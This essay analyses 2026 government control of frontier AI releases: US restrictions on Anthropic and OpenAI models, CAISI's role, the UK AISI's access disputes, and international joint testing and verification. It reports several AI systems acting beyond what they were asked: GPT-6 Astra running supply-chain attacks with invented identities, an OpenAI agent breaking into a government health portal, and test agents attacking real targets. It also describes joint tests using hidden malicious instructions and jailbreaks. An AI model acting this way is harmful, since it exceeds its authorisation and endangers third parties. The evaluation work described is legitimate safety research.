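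On Friday 26 June, OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies, a number given in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Descriptions of the government's role varied. OpenAI's announcement said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, Altman had told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

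OpenAI cited no law that required it to comply. It called the preview a short-term step and the best route to a wide release, but objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default". The company had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites a source who said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval.

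The limit ended after further tests and meetings. On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. That night the company announced that it would launch publicly on Thursday 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official objected to the description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

### What CAISI contributed

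CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before it went offline, according to Transformer, and CAISI's head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. Politico did not name him among the officials in the first White House discussions. The following Monday he held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration. Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence, and that the outcome depended on a contest between people close to the president. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed Commerce to help Anthropic reopen access.

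Kessler described a larger role for CAISI when he testified in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's function. If CAISI's work informed the order, its finding is very important, but the only public description of it comes from Anthropic. The company wrote on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

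If CAISI already thought so on 12 June, Commerce acted despite its own testers' view. If CAISI reached that view later, its tests may have helped Anthropic get the order lifted. Outsiders can't tell which, because CAISI has published no report on either set of safeguards. The halt on publication also meant that the public learned CAISI's opinion from the company CAISI had tested, which had an obvious interest in quoting the favourable part.

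CAISI tested GPT-5.6 before its wide release, while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. CAISI's tests may therefore have been a condition of the launch, although the White House denies that there was anything to approve. Nobody has published the result or a passing score, so it is impossible to know whether a worse result would have kept GPT-5.6 restricted for longer.

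Transformer found that the developers' own safety reports on these models list several vulnerabilities discovered by Britain's AISI and none discovered by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or it may have reported its findings privately.

### Advising, triggering and deciding

An institute can influence a release by giving advice, triggering a rule or making the decision itself. Suppose, for example, that an institute tests whether a model can complete an attack on a simulated company network, and the model succeeds in four of ten attempts.

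An advisory institute sends its test results to officials, who may act on them, ignore them or prefer someone else's evidence. CAISI was in this position in June. Advice alone places little burden on a developer, so companies have reason to cooperate. But officials can choose to cite the tests only when they agree with the results.

A trigger is a rule, written in advance, that sets what follows from a test result. For instance, any model that succeeds at least three times in ten might have to stay with approved partners for 60 days. The institute only measures, and whoever wrote the rule has made the policy choice. This makes favouritism harder, since a minister can't easily exempt a friendly company after seeing its score.

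A trigger also gives small errors serious consequences. A model with a long-run success rate of 25% should pass under this rule, but in ten attempts it has about a 47% chance of succeeding at least three times and being restricted by bad luck. If the rule instead required at least 30 successes in 100 attempts, the chance would fall to about 15%. A trigger therefore needs many more tests than advice does, and developers will dispute every detail of how the institute runs them.

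An institute that decides has its own legal power to restrict the model. It could weigh the four successes against the strength of the safeguards, the model's value to defenders and what people can already do with other models. This handles unusual cases better than a fixed rule would, but it gives the institute wide discretion. Developers would reasonably expect published reasons and a right of appeal, and would start treating the institute's staff as regulators.

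The executive order's trigger is weak because crossing the NSA's threshold only makes possible a review that the developer can decline. In June even this trigger was not in place, because officials had not finished defining the threshold. Lutnick had the formal power to decide on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and senior White House officials took part in the decision. For GPT-5.6, White House offices made a request and OpenAI agreed.

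In its June statement, Anthropic supported letting a government body block the release of unsafe models, provided that a statute set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. The Brennan Center wanted Congress to go further. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) noted that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and possibly license them.

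### Approved partners and the word "voluntary"

The June arrangements continued after the two cases. In mid-July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the lists of partners who get their most capable cyber models. Until then, each company had chosen the members of its own partner programme, Glasswing at Anthropic and Daybreak at OpenAI. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed the report and linked the change to Gold Eagle, a new government clearing house for software vulnerabilities. One of CNBC's sources said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models.

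The messages about trusted partners that the government withheld from Protect Democracy fit this account, since officials were still sending them in September.

Control over partners works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers, because once a company publishes a model's weights, there is no partner list to approve or access to switch off. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out at about the time of CNBC's report, and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, called its strong showing against American models "concerning". He argued that America would lose the race if it slowed its own companies while the rest of the world ignored its rules. His argument is strongest where open models can do the same damage as restricted ones. In their July tests, AISI and CAISI found that K3 was still well behind the best American models at hacking, so the restrictions may have given defenders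 some time.

Critics describe the arrangement as licensing without a licensing law. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI before turning against some of its decisions, told Fortune that the country had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor" licensing regime. They worry mainly that companies have no published criteria to meet and nowhere to appeal if officials turn them down. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but complained of "a moving target" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.

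The White House responds that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. It points out that the June order rules out mandatory licensing, and it describes all testing and meetings as voluntary. Officials also defend their actions against Anthropic as a response to an emergency. One told Turkiye Today that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*.

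The emergency defence has some merit. Fable 5 was already in public use, no statute provided a tailored procedure, and both companies made their models publicly available within three weeks of the restrictions starting. The claim about voluntariness is much harder to accept. Anthropic was under a licence requirement. OpenAI was not, but an administration official had told Axios on the weekend of the takedown that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration.

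In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the order's process. A developer can still refuse to take part, but it has to expect that it could lose much of its market.

In June, the New York Times reported that the administration was also pressing Meta, which had not been restricted, to submit its models for voluntary review (relayed in thezvi's blog post *The Once And Future Fable #4*). Meta was the last large developer without an agreement and said it hoped to sign one soon.

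### Who CAISI answers to

An adviser's findings are useful only if officials hear them and the adviser feels free to report bad news. CAISI has had trouble with both. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. He had not been there long enough to produce an unwelcome finding, so his removal suggests that political loyalties affect appointments more than it suggests that the White House punishes particular results. It still showed his successor how insecure the job was. That successor resigned after a few months.

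The request for staff to report informally to a White House office is less well established than these departures. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) attributes the claim to two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the institute.

Critics of the arrangement told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, or let politics affect decisions on cybersecurity and biological weapons. An informal arrangement makes such interference harder to detect. Congress can later ask for a written report that a department ignored, but there may be no record of a phone call in which a White House aide persuaded the tester to soften a report.

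Others think that CAISSI, as the institute is now called, could gain prominence and perhaps money from being closer to the president. The events of June support this view, because the White House made the important decisions and CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on them. Regular contact with White House officials might have let the institute tell them its view of Fable 5's safeguards before they acted.

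Britain's experience suggests that an institute can be close to a head of government without being silenced. AISI's chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and AISI still published its embarrassing August report on its own failed test. But because AISI could publish its findings, ministers who ignored or distorted them risked being caught. CAISI lost much of that protection when officials told it to stop publishing its assessments. Bills in Congress would give CAISI a legal basis, but unless it can also publish, a closer relationship with the White House will make it easier to pressure, and outsiders will have no way to see whether the pressure worked.

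## New American models withheld from British testers

AISI had access to Anthropic's June models before Washington restricted them. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release. In September AISI did not get Anthropic's next Mythos model, and reports followed that the White House wanted American officials to see new models before the British did.

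### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. As with Mythos 5, only approved partners in Project Glasswing could use it, but this time Anthropic said it was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the announcement, which added that Anthropic was working with the US government to bring in more partners in the US and abroad as quickly as possible.

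About a week later the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the FT called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch. That can't be right for AISI's whole history, since the Ada Lovelace Institute found in 2024 that three of four companies had not handed over their newest models.

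The paper's account of the reaction in London comes from unnamed British officials. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the article, says national security officials feared that AISI would stop getting the most advanced models. Some in Whitehall suspected that the Trump administration had asked Anthropic to hold Mythos 5.1 back, but nobody had confirmed it. In August, before the release, the Financial Times had reported that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access would mean.

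The government was calmer in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release the previous week (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

### De Zoete's letter

The main document in the dispute is a September letter from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), a letter of 7 September, Byrne had already complained that the committee had waited almost two months for a reply to its meeting request, and that AISI had then proposed a date when members would be away.

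According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear at release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He also confirmed that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a further claim that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

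If no foreign organisation had Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had not singled out Britain. Consistent with this, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have Mythos 5.1 either, though it began testing the older Mythos 5 that month after lengthy talks. However, De Zoete was relaying what Anthropic had said, and the passages that news outlets quoted don't make clear who made the decision, whether AISI had asked for the model or when it might get it.

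AISI published results for Astra on 28 September, so the claim about that model is easier to check. The general assurance is weaker than it sounds, because "a range of models" could leave out several important ones. If AISI had been getting every major model, this would have been a natural place to say so.

### The White House request

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* identifies Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald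 Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

All three sources were anonymous, but they came from both governments, so the request is better established than the June instruction to CAISI to stop publishing, which rests on one newspaper's American sources. Still, neither government has acknowledged the request on the record. Stan reported that neither company would comment. The White House did not reply to Politico or Bloomberg.

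It is also unclear when officials made the request and which models it covered. ITPro connected it with the launches of 22 September. Politico treated the handling of Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic was complying, which would date the request to August or earlier. The administration official said that an American review before sharing "has been our policy with every new frontier model". AISI's early test of Astra fits that policy only if American officials had already finished reviewing the model or had made an exception.

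AISI's own accident in July might also explain why Mythos 5.1 was withheld. AISI had suspended its tests of Mythos after agents attacked real targets over an open internet connection, and in a post of 1 October AISI (2026) described security work still to be done. Anthropic or American officials might reasonably have hesitated to send it a stronger model. But OpenAI let AISI test Astra in the same period, and nobody has reported that the accident was the reason.

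The table separates what named officials have confirmed from what rests on anonymous sources.

| Model | Did AISI have it before release? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, by June 2026 | Yes | A minister in the House of Lords |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, 1 September | No | De Zoete's letter |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, early September | Yes | De Zoete's letter and the Cabinet Office |
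| Anthropic's Opus 5.5, 22 September | Unconfirmed; reports suggest not | Unnamed American and British officials |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | Unconfirmed; reports suggest not | Unnamed American and British officials |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Tests were under way on 12 October | The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan |

Mythos 5.1 is the only model in the dispute that AISI is known to have missed. The Indian Express noted in October that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

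### The American reasons

The senior official first pointed out to Politico that OpenAI and Anthropic are "American companies". On this view, it is natural for their own government to examine a new model before a foreign government does. As a practical reason, the official said the White House wanted to make American systems secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

This applies the head-start argument for secrecy to an ally. AISI works with Britain's intelligence agencies, so lending it a model also lets a foreign government learn what the model can do.

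AISI's findings can also spread quickly. In April the British government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* used AISI's results to warn that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was substantially better at hacking than any model AISI had assessed before. The letter added that AISI now thought such capabilities were doubling every four months, down from its previous estimate of eight. An American official who wanted time to fix federal networks might have preferred the letter to come later.

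Recent accidents made officials more cautious. The day before Politico's report, Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June. The break-in is a clearer reason to test models carefully before anyone uses them than to keep them from AISI, whose job is to find such behaviour.

Some commentators saw a political motive. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Officials who think that way could see a British-led network of testers that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The American lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's rules on online speech. No official has given either reason, but if either played a part, better security at AISI would not be enough to win back access.

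The head-start argument justifies delaying AISI's access better than it justifies denying it. If American officials need three weeks to protect their systems, AISI could get the model in the fourth week. But the June executive order sets no minimum interval between the American review and public release, so a developer could launch too soon for AISI to complete its standard tests, even if everyone complied with the order.

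The British can't read the detailed rules either. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent by American advocacy groups on 9 September, asked President Trump to publish the framework that gives the federal government priority access to new models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) linked that secrecy to British fears that Washington would become the only reviewer of advanced AI.

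### The British reasons

Britain's best argument is that AISI finds problems other testers miss, and Transformer's comparison of developers' safety reports supports it. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks nobody had asked for, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the model invented identities and slipped malicious code into imitation software projects. The finding matters as much to American customers as to British ones. AISI published it four days after Politico's report, while British ministers were trying to protect the institute's access, so the dispute did not deter it from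 publishing.

The government also argued that the risks "do not stop at national borders", a phrase it repeated throughout September. An agent that escapes from an American computer can attack a British hospital, and criminals anywhere can misuse a model on general sale. This is a reason to share findings, and to share the model where British testers could find something new, but it doesn't settle who should test first.

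### What each side could lose

According to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's article, the companies had to choose between shutting out one of the world's best-resourced government testers and angering the Trump White House. A company that shut out AISI would lose free expert testing and some goodwill in London, but angering the White House could hurt it far more, as Anthropic had learned in June. Commerce had kept the right to bring back its export licences, and Anthropic, valued at close to $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public within weeks.

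Washington could also lose by keeping AISI out. Flaws that AISI would have found before release might reach American users, while CAISI was short of staff and money. Allies could grow less willing to rely on American technology. After the June restrictions, the European Commission warned that security was a shared problem and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. If Britain gave up on voluntary access, it might pass binding rules for American developers, which the Trump administration would like even less.

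Britain had the most to lose, because without early access it would learn about a dangerous new capability at the same time as everyone else, or later if the developer served only Americans. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had just presented Britain, on a trip to the United Nations, as an "honest broker" between countries on AI, with AISI in a leading role. He had also promised to make AI central to Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. AISI would be a poor basis for either plan if it couldn't obtain the newest models. McBride thought any British strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious".

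Britain had little choice but to wait for access to new American models. It could test a model after release like any other customer, but by then the safeguards would be on and the public would already be using a model with any flaws it had. Britain could not do even that with Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic offered it only to American organisations.

### When the developer is willing

AISI can keep a developer's goodwill by protecting trade secrets and reporting flaws privately, but neither helps much if the developer would gladly give it access to the model but fears its own government.

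In the invented example used earlier for AISI's bargain with developers, cooperation was worth 10 to the developer and the expected loss from an adverse finding was 8, so the developer cooperated. Suppose that lending AISI the model also carries a 10% chance that Washington responds with restrictions that would lose the developer 150. That adds 0.1 × 150 = 15 to the expected loss, bringing it to 23, so the developer refuses. Even if AISI removed the loss of 8 by promising to publish nothing, the remaining 15 would still exceed the benefit of 10. If AISI published as before, the developer would cooperate only if the chance of punishment fell below (10 − 8) ÷ 150, or about 1.3%.

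AISI has almost no influence over that probability. Ministers have to negotiate to reduce it, and they may have to offer things unrelated to testing.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded to the Mythos 5.1 report by saying that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could require companies to submit their models as a condition of doing business in Britain, but it could not cancel an American export control. A company facing conflicting orders would probably obey the American government, because its headquarters and most of its computers are in the United States, and keep the model out of Britain. Mandatory testing would still deal with developers that withheld models for their own reasons, and it might strengthen British ministers' position in talks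 with Washington.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the government stopped Anthropic from sharing Mythos 5.1 with AISI or was a convenient excuse for withholding it. Anthropic said it wanted to widen access quickly, and it had shared its models with AISI for years. But Bloomberg reported that it gave AISI no explanation for withholding this one.

### The October arrangement

On 12 October Narayan said in a speech at Imperial College London that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that Britain had worked with the US government and the developers in the previous weeks "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He mentioned talks at the UN General Assembly and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles had hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Telegraph,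 which reported the story first, credited Narayan's own lobbying.

Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV Profit, described the result as the reversal of an American policy that had required White House approval first. Narayan's word "retain" suggests that nothing had been lost. Both descriptions may be slightly inaccurate. American officials had described a policy about which government sees a model first, and Washington could keep its first look while AISI still gets each model before the public does. That would satisfy both governments, but AISI would have only the time left between the American review and public release.

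Narayan's single example, Gemini 4 Argon, is weak evidence that the September problem was over. Google made that model, and the reported White House request went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's AI laboratory is also headquartered in London, which may make its models easier for AISI to obtain. Narayan did not say AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5, and the coverage of his speech quotes no American official confirming a change of policy.

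Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. His caution seems right. Neither government has published an agreement, and if the original request was as informal as the reports suggest, the White House could easily repeat it. American policy appears to have changed within three weeks of becoming public, which shows that lobbying can work but also that the policy can change quickly.

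Shared interest is the better reason to expect the arrangement to survive. AISI's tests help American companies and have few downsides for Washington once its own review is complete. The incentive to share models is weakest for those with the most sensitive hacking abilities, which AISI most needs to see.

Later evidence is mostly inconclusive. By mid-November AISI had published no evaluation of Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. This doesn't prove that it lacked access to the models, because it doesn't publish everything it tests. However, it had published its Astra results within a month of that model's release.

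The government could resolve this by giving the date on which AISI received each model, without revealing what the tests found. It has generally declined to. In January an MP or peer asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". Yet ministers and officials volunteered the names of Mythos and Fable in June, Astra in September and Argon in October, each time to show that access was good. When they don't name a model, the public can't tell whether AISI is testing it quietly or never received it.

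## Joint tests in the international network

AISI and CAISI also belong to an international network of testing institutes, which had published three joint tests by July 2025. The tests explain a good deal about why competent laboratories get different scores from the same model. None of the tests appears to have used an unreleased frontier model.

### Members and mission

The network grew out of a statement that governments signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced the network there, and the Commerce and State departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco that November. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement and might have joined, but Kenya became the tenth member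 instead, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). China was absent, although it had attended the Bletchley summit (Silicon UK, *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*).

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities in its mission statement: research, common testing practices, shared ways of interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. It qualified each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Members therefore never promised to share any particular result, and the network has no power to inspect or approve anything.

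The United States led at the start but soon stepped back. Its institute helped run the first joint test in 2024, but the country is not listed as a participant in the next two. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names.

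The United States remained in the network. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published after the network met in Seoul in July 2026, lists it among ten members. American methods also remained influential. The network finished its first best-practice guidance that month, building on a NIST document, and the third joint test used CAISI's published code for a set of hacking tasks.

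The July list contained only the ten founders, although more countries now have institutes or plan to. CEPA counts Germany, Brazil, Israel and China among the newcomers. In June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to create an institute, and in September four cities were still competing to host it, as Wählisch (2026) describes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*. China's institute remains outside the network.

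The July 2026 guidance covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and record what they did. AISI's account of the meeting mentions no fourth joint test. Members planned to work next on guidance for testing agents.

### The three tests

| Test, with date first published | Participants | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, a knowledge test in 14 languages |
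| Second, February 2025 | All members except the United States | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages |
| Third, July 2025: leaks and fraud | All members except the United States | One closed and one open-weight model, both unnamed | Agent tasks in nine languages |
| Third, July 2025: hacking | Britain, the EU and Australia ran the tests; Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse them | Two unnamed, openly released models | 119 hacking challenges |

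For the pilot, the three institutes chose easy public benchmarks because they wanted to compare their methods rather than learn anything new about Llama. According to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Singapore at first scored the model at 89.9% in mathematics, while the American institute got 96.4%. The teams shared their code and transcripts and found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on their length. After the correction, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%, compared with Britain's 94.8%.

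The scores for reading comprehension were further apart, at 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. No team had made a mistake this time, but the American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions. Britain and the United States gave margins of error of 0.4 points or less, yet their scores differed by 9.4 points. Those margins cover only chance variation within one laboratory's method, not differences between methods.

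The second test was much bigger. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, Singapore ran the models, and each institute judged the answers in the languages its staff knew. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. They do not reveal which model got which score. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, especially against jailbreaks.

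Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on slightly different computing set-ups to see whether the differences affected the results. The institutes also compared human judgements with those of an AI judge. The human and AI judgements differed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The AI judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway.

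Some disagreements came from differences in national law rather than from the software. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's annotators pointed out that the request was harmless in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016. An international standard for "unsafe" answers would have to deal with many such cases.

The third test examined agents rather than chatbots. In the part on leaks and fraud, agents with simulated tools received either malicious orders or ordinary tasks with a malicious instruction hidden in the material. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted a pass when the agent behaved safely. The closed model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the open one about 23%. These averages reflect both safety and competence. Canada's team noticed that agents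 often failed to finish harmful tasks in Farsi because they couldn't use the tools properly. The team expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they improved.

In the hacking part, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the same baseline tests, then each changed different settings. Changing the prompt or removing a tool made little difference. Raising the agents' limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) also barely improved their results, though the institutes warned that a low limit could make more capable models look weaker than they are.

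They found faults in the test environment too. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. The report also contradicts itself about temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Its analysis shows that raising the temperature hurt Model E and not Model F, but its list of key findings reverses the two. Outsiders could catch this error, like the mismatched o1 scores of 2024, only because the institutes had published their work in detail.

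The institutes published the reports on all three tests, and the prompts from the second. They didn't name the closed model in the third test or say whether it was on sale, so it is the only model whose release status is unclear. It was probably a commercial product, because South Korea's team could run it five times at each of 11 temperatures and nobody mentions special access from a developer.

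Britain and the United States tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 at about the same time as the pilot, but outside the network. The network has never had to decide which of its ten members may see an unreleased model.

### What members can share

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) sorts information into three groups. Britain and America should share some by default, such as definitions of an AI incident and standards for running evaluations. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed methods and most test results. They should keep unreleased models and pre-release test results out of the network, although they might share these with particular allies.

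The table applies similar reasoning to six kinds of information. The ratings are matters of judgement.

| Information | Safety gain | Loss of national advantage | Loss of developer confidence | Suitable audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Moderate: countries can compare incidents and results | None | None | Everyone, including rivals |
| Test methods | High: new institutes avoid old mistakes | Low, except for ways of drawing out dangerous abilities | Low | Everyone, without the attack techniques |
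| Test items | Moderate: others can repeat a test | Moderate: rivals learn what testers look for | Low, although developers could train on leaked items | Network members, with some items held back |
| Results on public models | Moderate: institutes can check each other | Low: anyone can run the model | Low to moderate: the result may embarrass the developer | Everyone, once the developer has had time to fix flaws |
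| Results on unreleased models | High: allies can prepare their defences | High | High | A few close allies; the network after release |
| Details of dangerous capabilities | High for the people who must respond, otherwise small | Very high | High | The developer and the defenders who need them |

Sharing becomes riskier as the number of recipients grows. Suppose each institute holding a secret independently has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year. With two institutes, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98<sup>2</sup>, or about 4%. With ten, it is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%. The safety gain doesn't necessarily grow as well, since most recipients may be unable to do anything about a flaw in an American model except wait for its developer to fix it.

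Canada's institute is more willing than Thurnherr to share attack techniques. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends publishing as much as possible but withholding working jailbreak methods from the public. Trusted parties, including the network's members, could receive those methods securely. This would help smaller institutes, which otherwise have to rediscover each attack. But the European Union is also a member, and its AI Office regulates the companies whose models AISI borrows. A developer might tell AISI less if it expected a report on its weaknesses to reach that regulator.

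Thurnherr notes that her answers would change if governments could compel companies to share information, because keeping developers' trust would then matter less. That power would not address the other drawback, the risk of helping a competing country.

Governments seem to be sending their most sensitive material through smaller groups. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced on 13 October, commits both countries to share information about frontier risks and to explore coordinated evaluations. They will use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting where appropriate, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, so most of the network's members cannot use those channels. The dispute over AISI's access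 in September 2026 showed that, even within the alliance, the US government may want to see a model first.

### Verification between rivals

The network's members are on good terms, use many of the same tools and gain nothing from a wrong score. Rival states checking compliance with an agreement would have none of these advantages.

If a treaty banned any model that scored above 80 on the pilot's reading test, Llama would be banned on the American score of 82.7 but allowed on Singapore's 77.5 or Britain's 73.3. Honest institutes could therefore reach opposite verdicts, and a state accused of cheating would prefer the lower scores. The parties would have to agree beforehand on the code, the prompts, the number of attempts and how hard testers may try to bring out the model's ability. The pilot's participants similarly suggested registering a written test plan in advance.

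A distrustful state would also want to check the result. In the pilot, the institutes did this by exchanging code and complete transcripts. That is easy with Llama, but with a secret model, transcripts could reveal how the model reasons, and in a biology test they could contain instructions for making a weapon.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an outside evaluation must protect the privacy of both the model's owner and the evaluator, and that current methods protect the evaluator especially badly. The host can train its model to fail questions it already knows, and it can read secret questions when they reach its computers. AISI accepted a promise from American companies not to log its tests. It's hard to imagine the Pentagon and Beijing accepting the same promise from each other.

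As a partial solution, both sides could rehearse the whole test openly on a public model to check the method. The inspectors would then run it on the secret model on a sealed computer that both sides had examined, and only an agreed verdict would leave the room. Before the test, the host could record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could later use it to check that the host was using the same model. But a fingerprint can't rule out another model elsewhere, and building a computer that two intelligence services both trust would be difficult.

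Scher and colleagues avoid part of this problem in their draft treaty by limiting the computing power used in training. Inspectors can check a training plan against such a limit without agreeing on how capable the finished model is, though they would still need to find hidden sites.

The choice of inspectors matters as much as the method. National testing institutes have the right skills, but China would have good reason to suspect that a British or American inspector was also assessing its models for military purposes, and the United States would suspect a Chinese inspector of stealing American models. The draft treaty pairs American and Chinese inspectors, so at least neither country has to rely on the other's word. A third country could supply the chair or run the sealed computer. Singapore has the technical experience from the joint tests, but China would have to accept an inspector from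 a network it doesn't belong to.

The organisation that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is an attractive precedent. Its stations around the world detect shock waves in the ground, the sea and the air, and collect traces of radioactive material. From Vienna, it gives all member states the raw readings and its own analysis. A government that distrusts the analysis can ask its own scientists to redo it. The system works even though the treaty has never entered into force and inspectors can't yet demand to visit a suspicious site.

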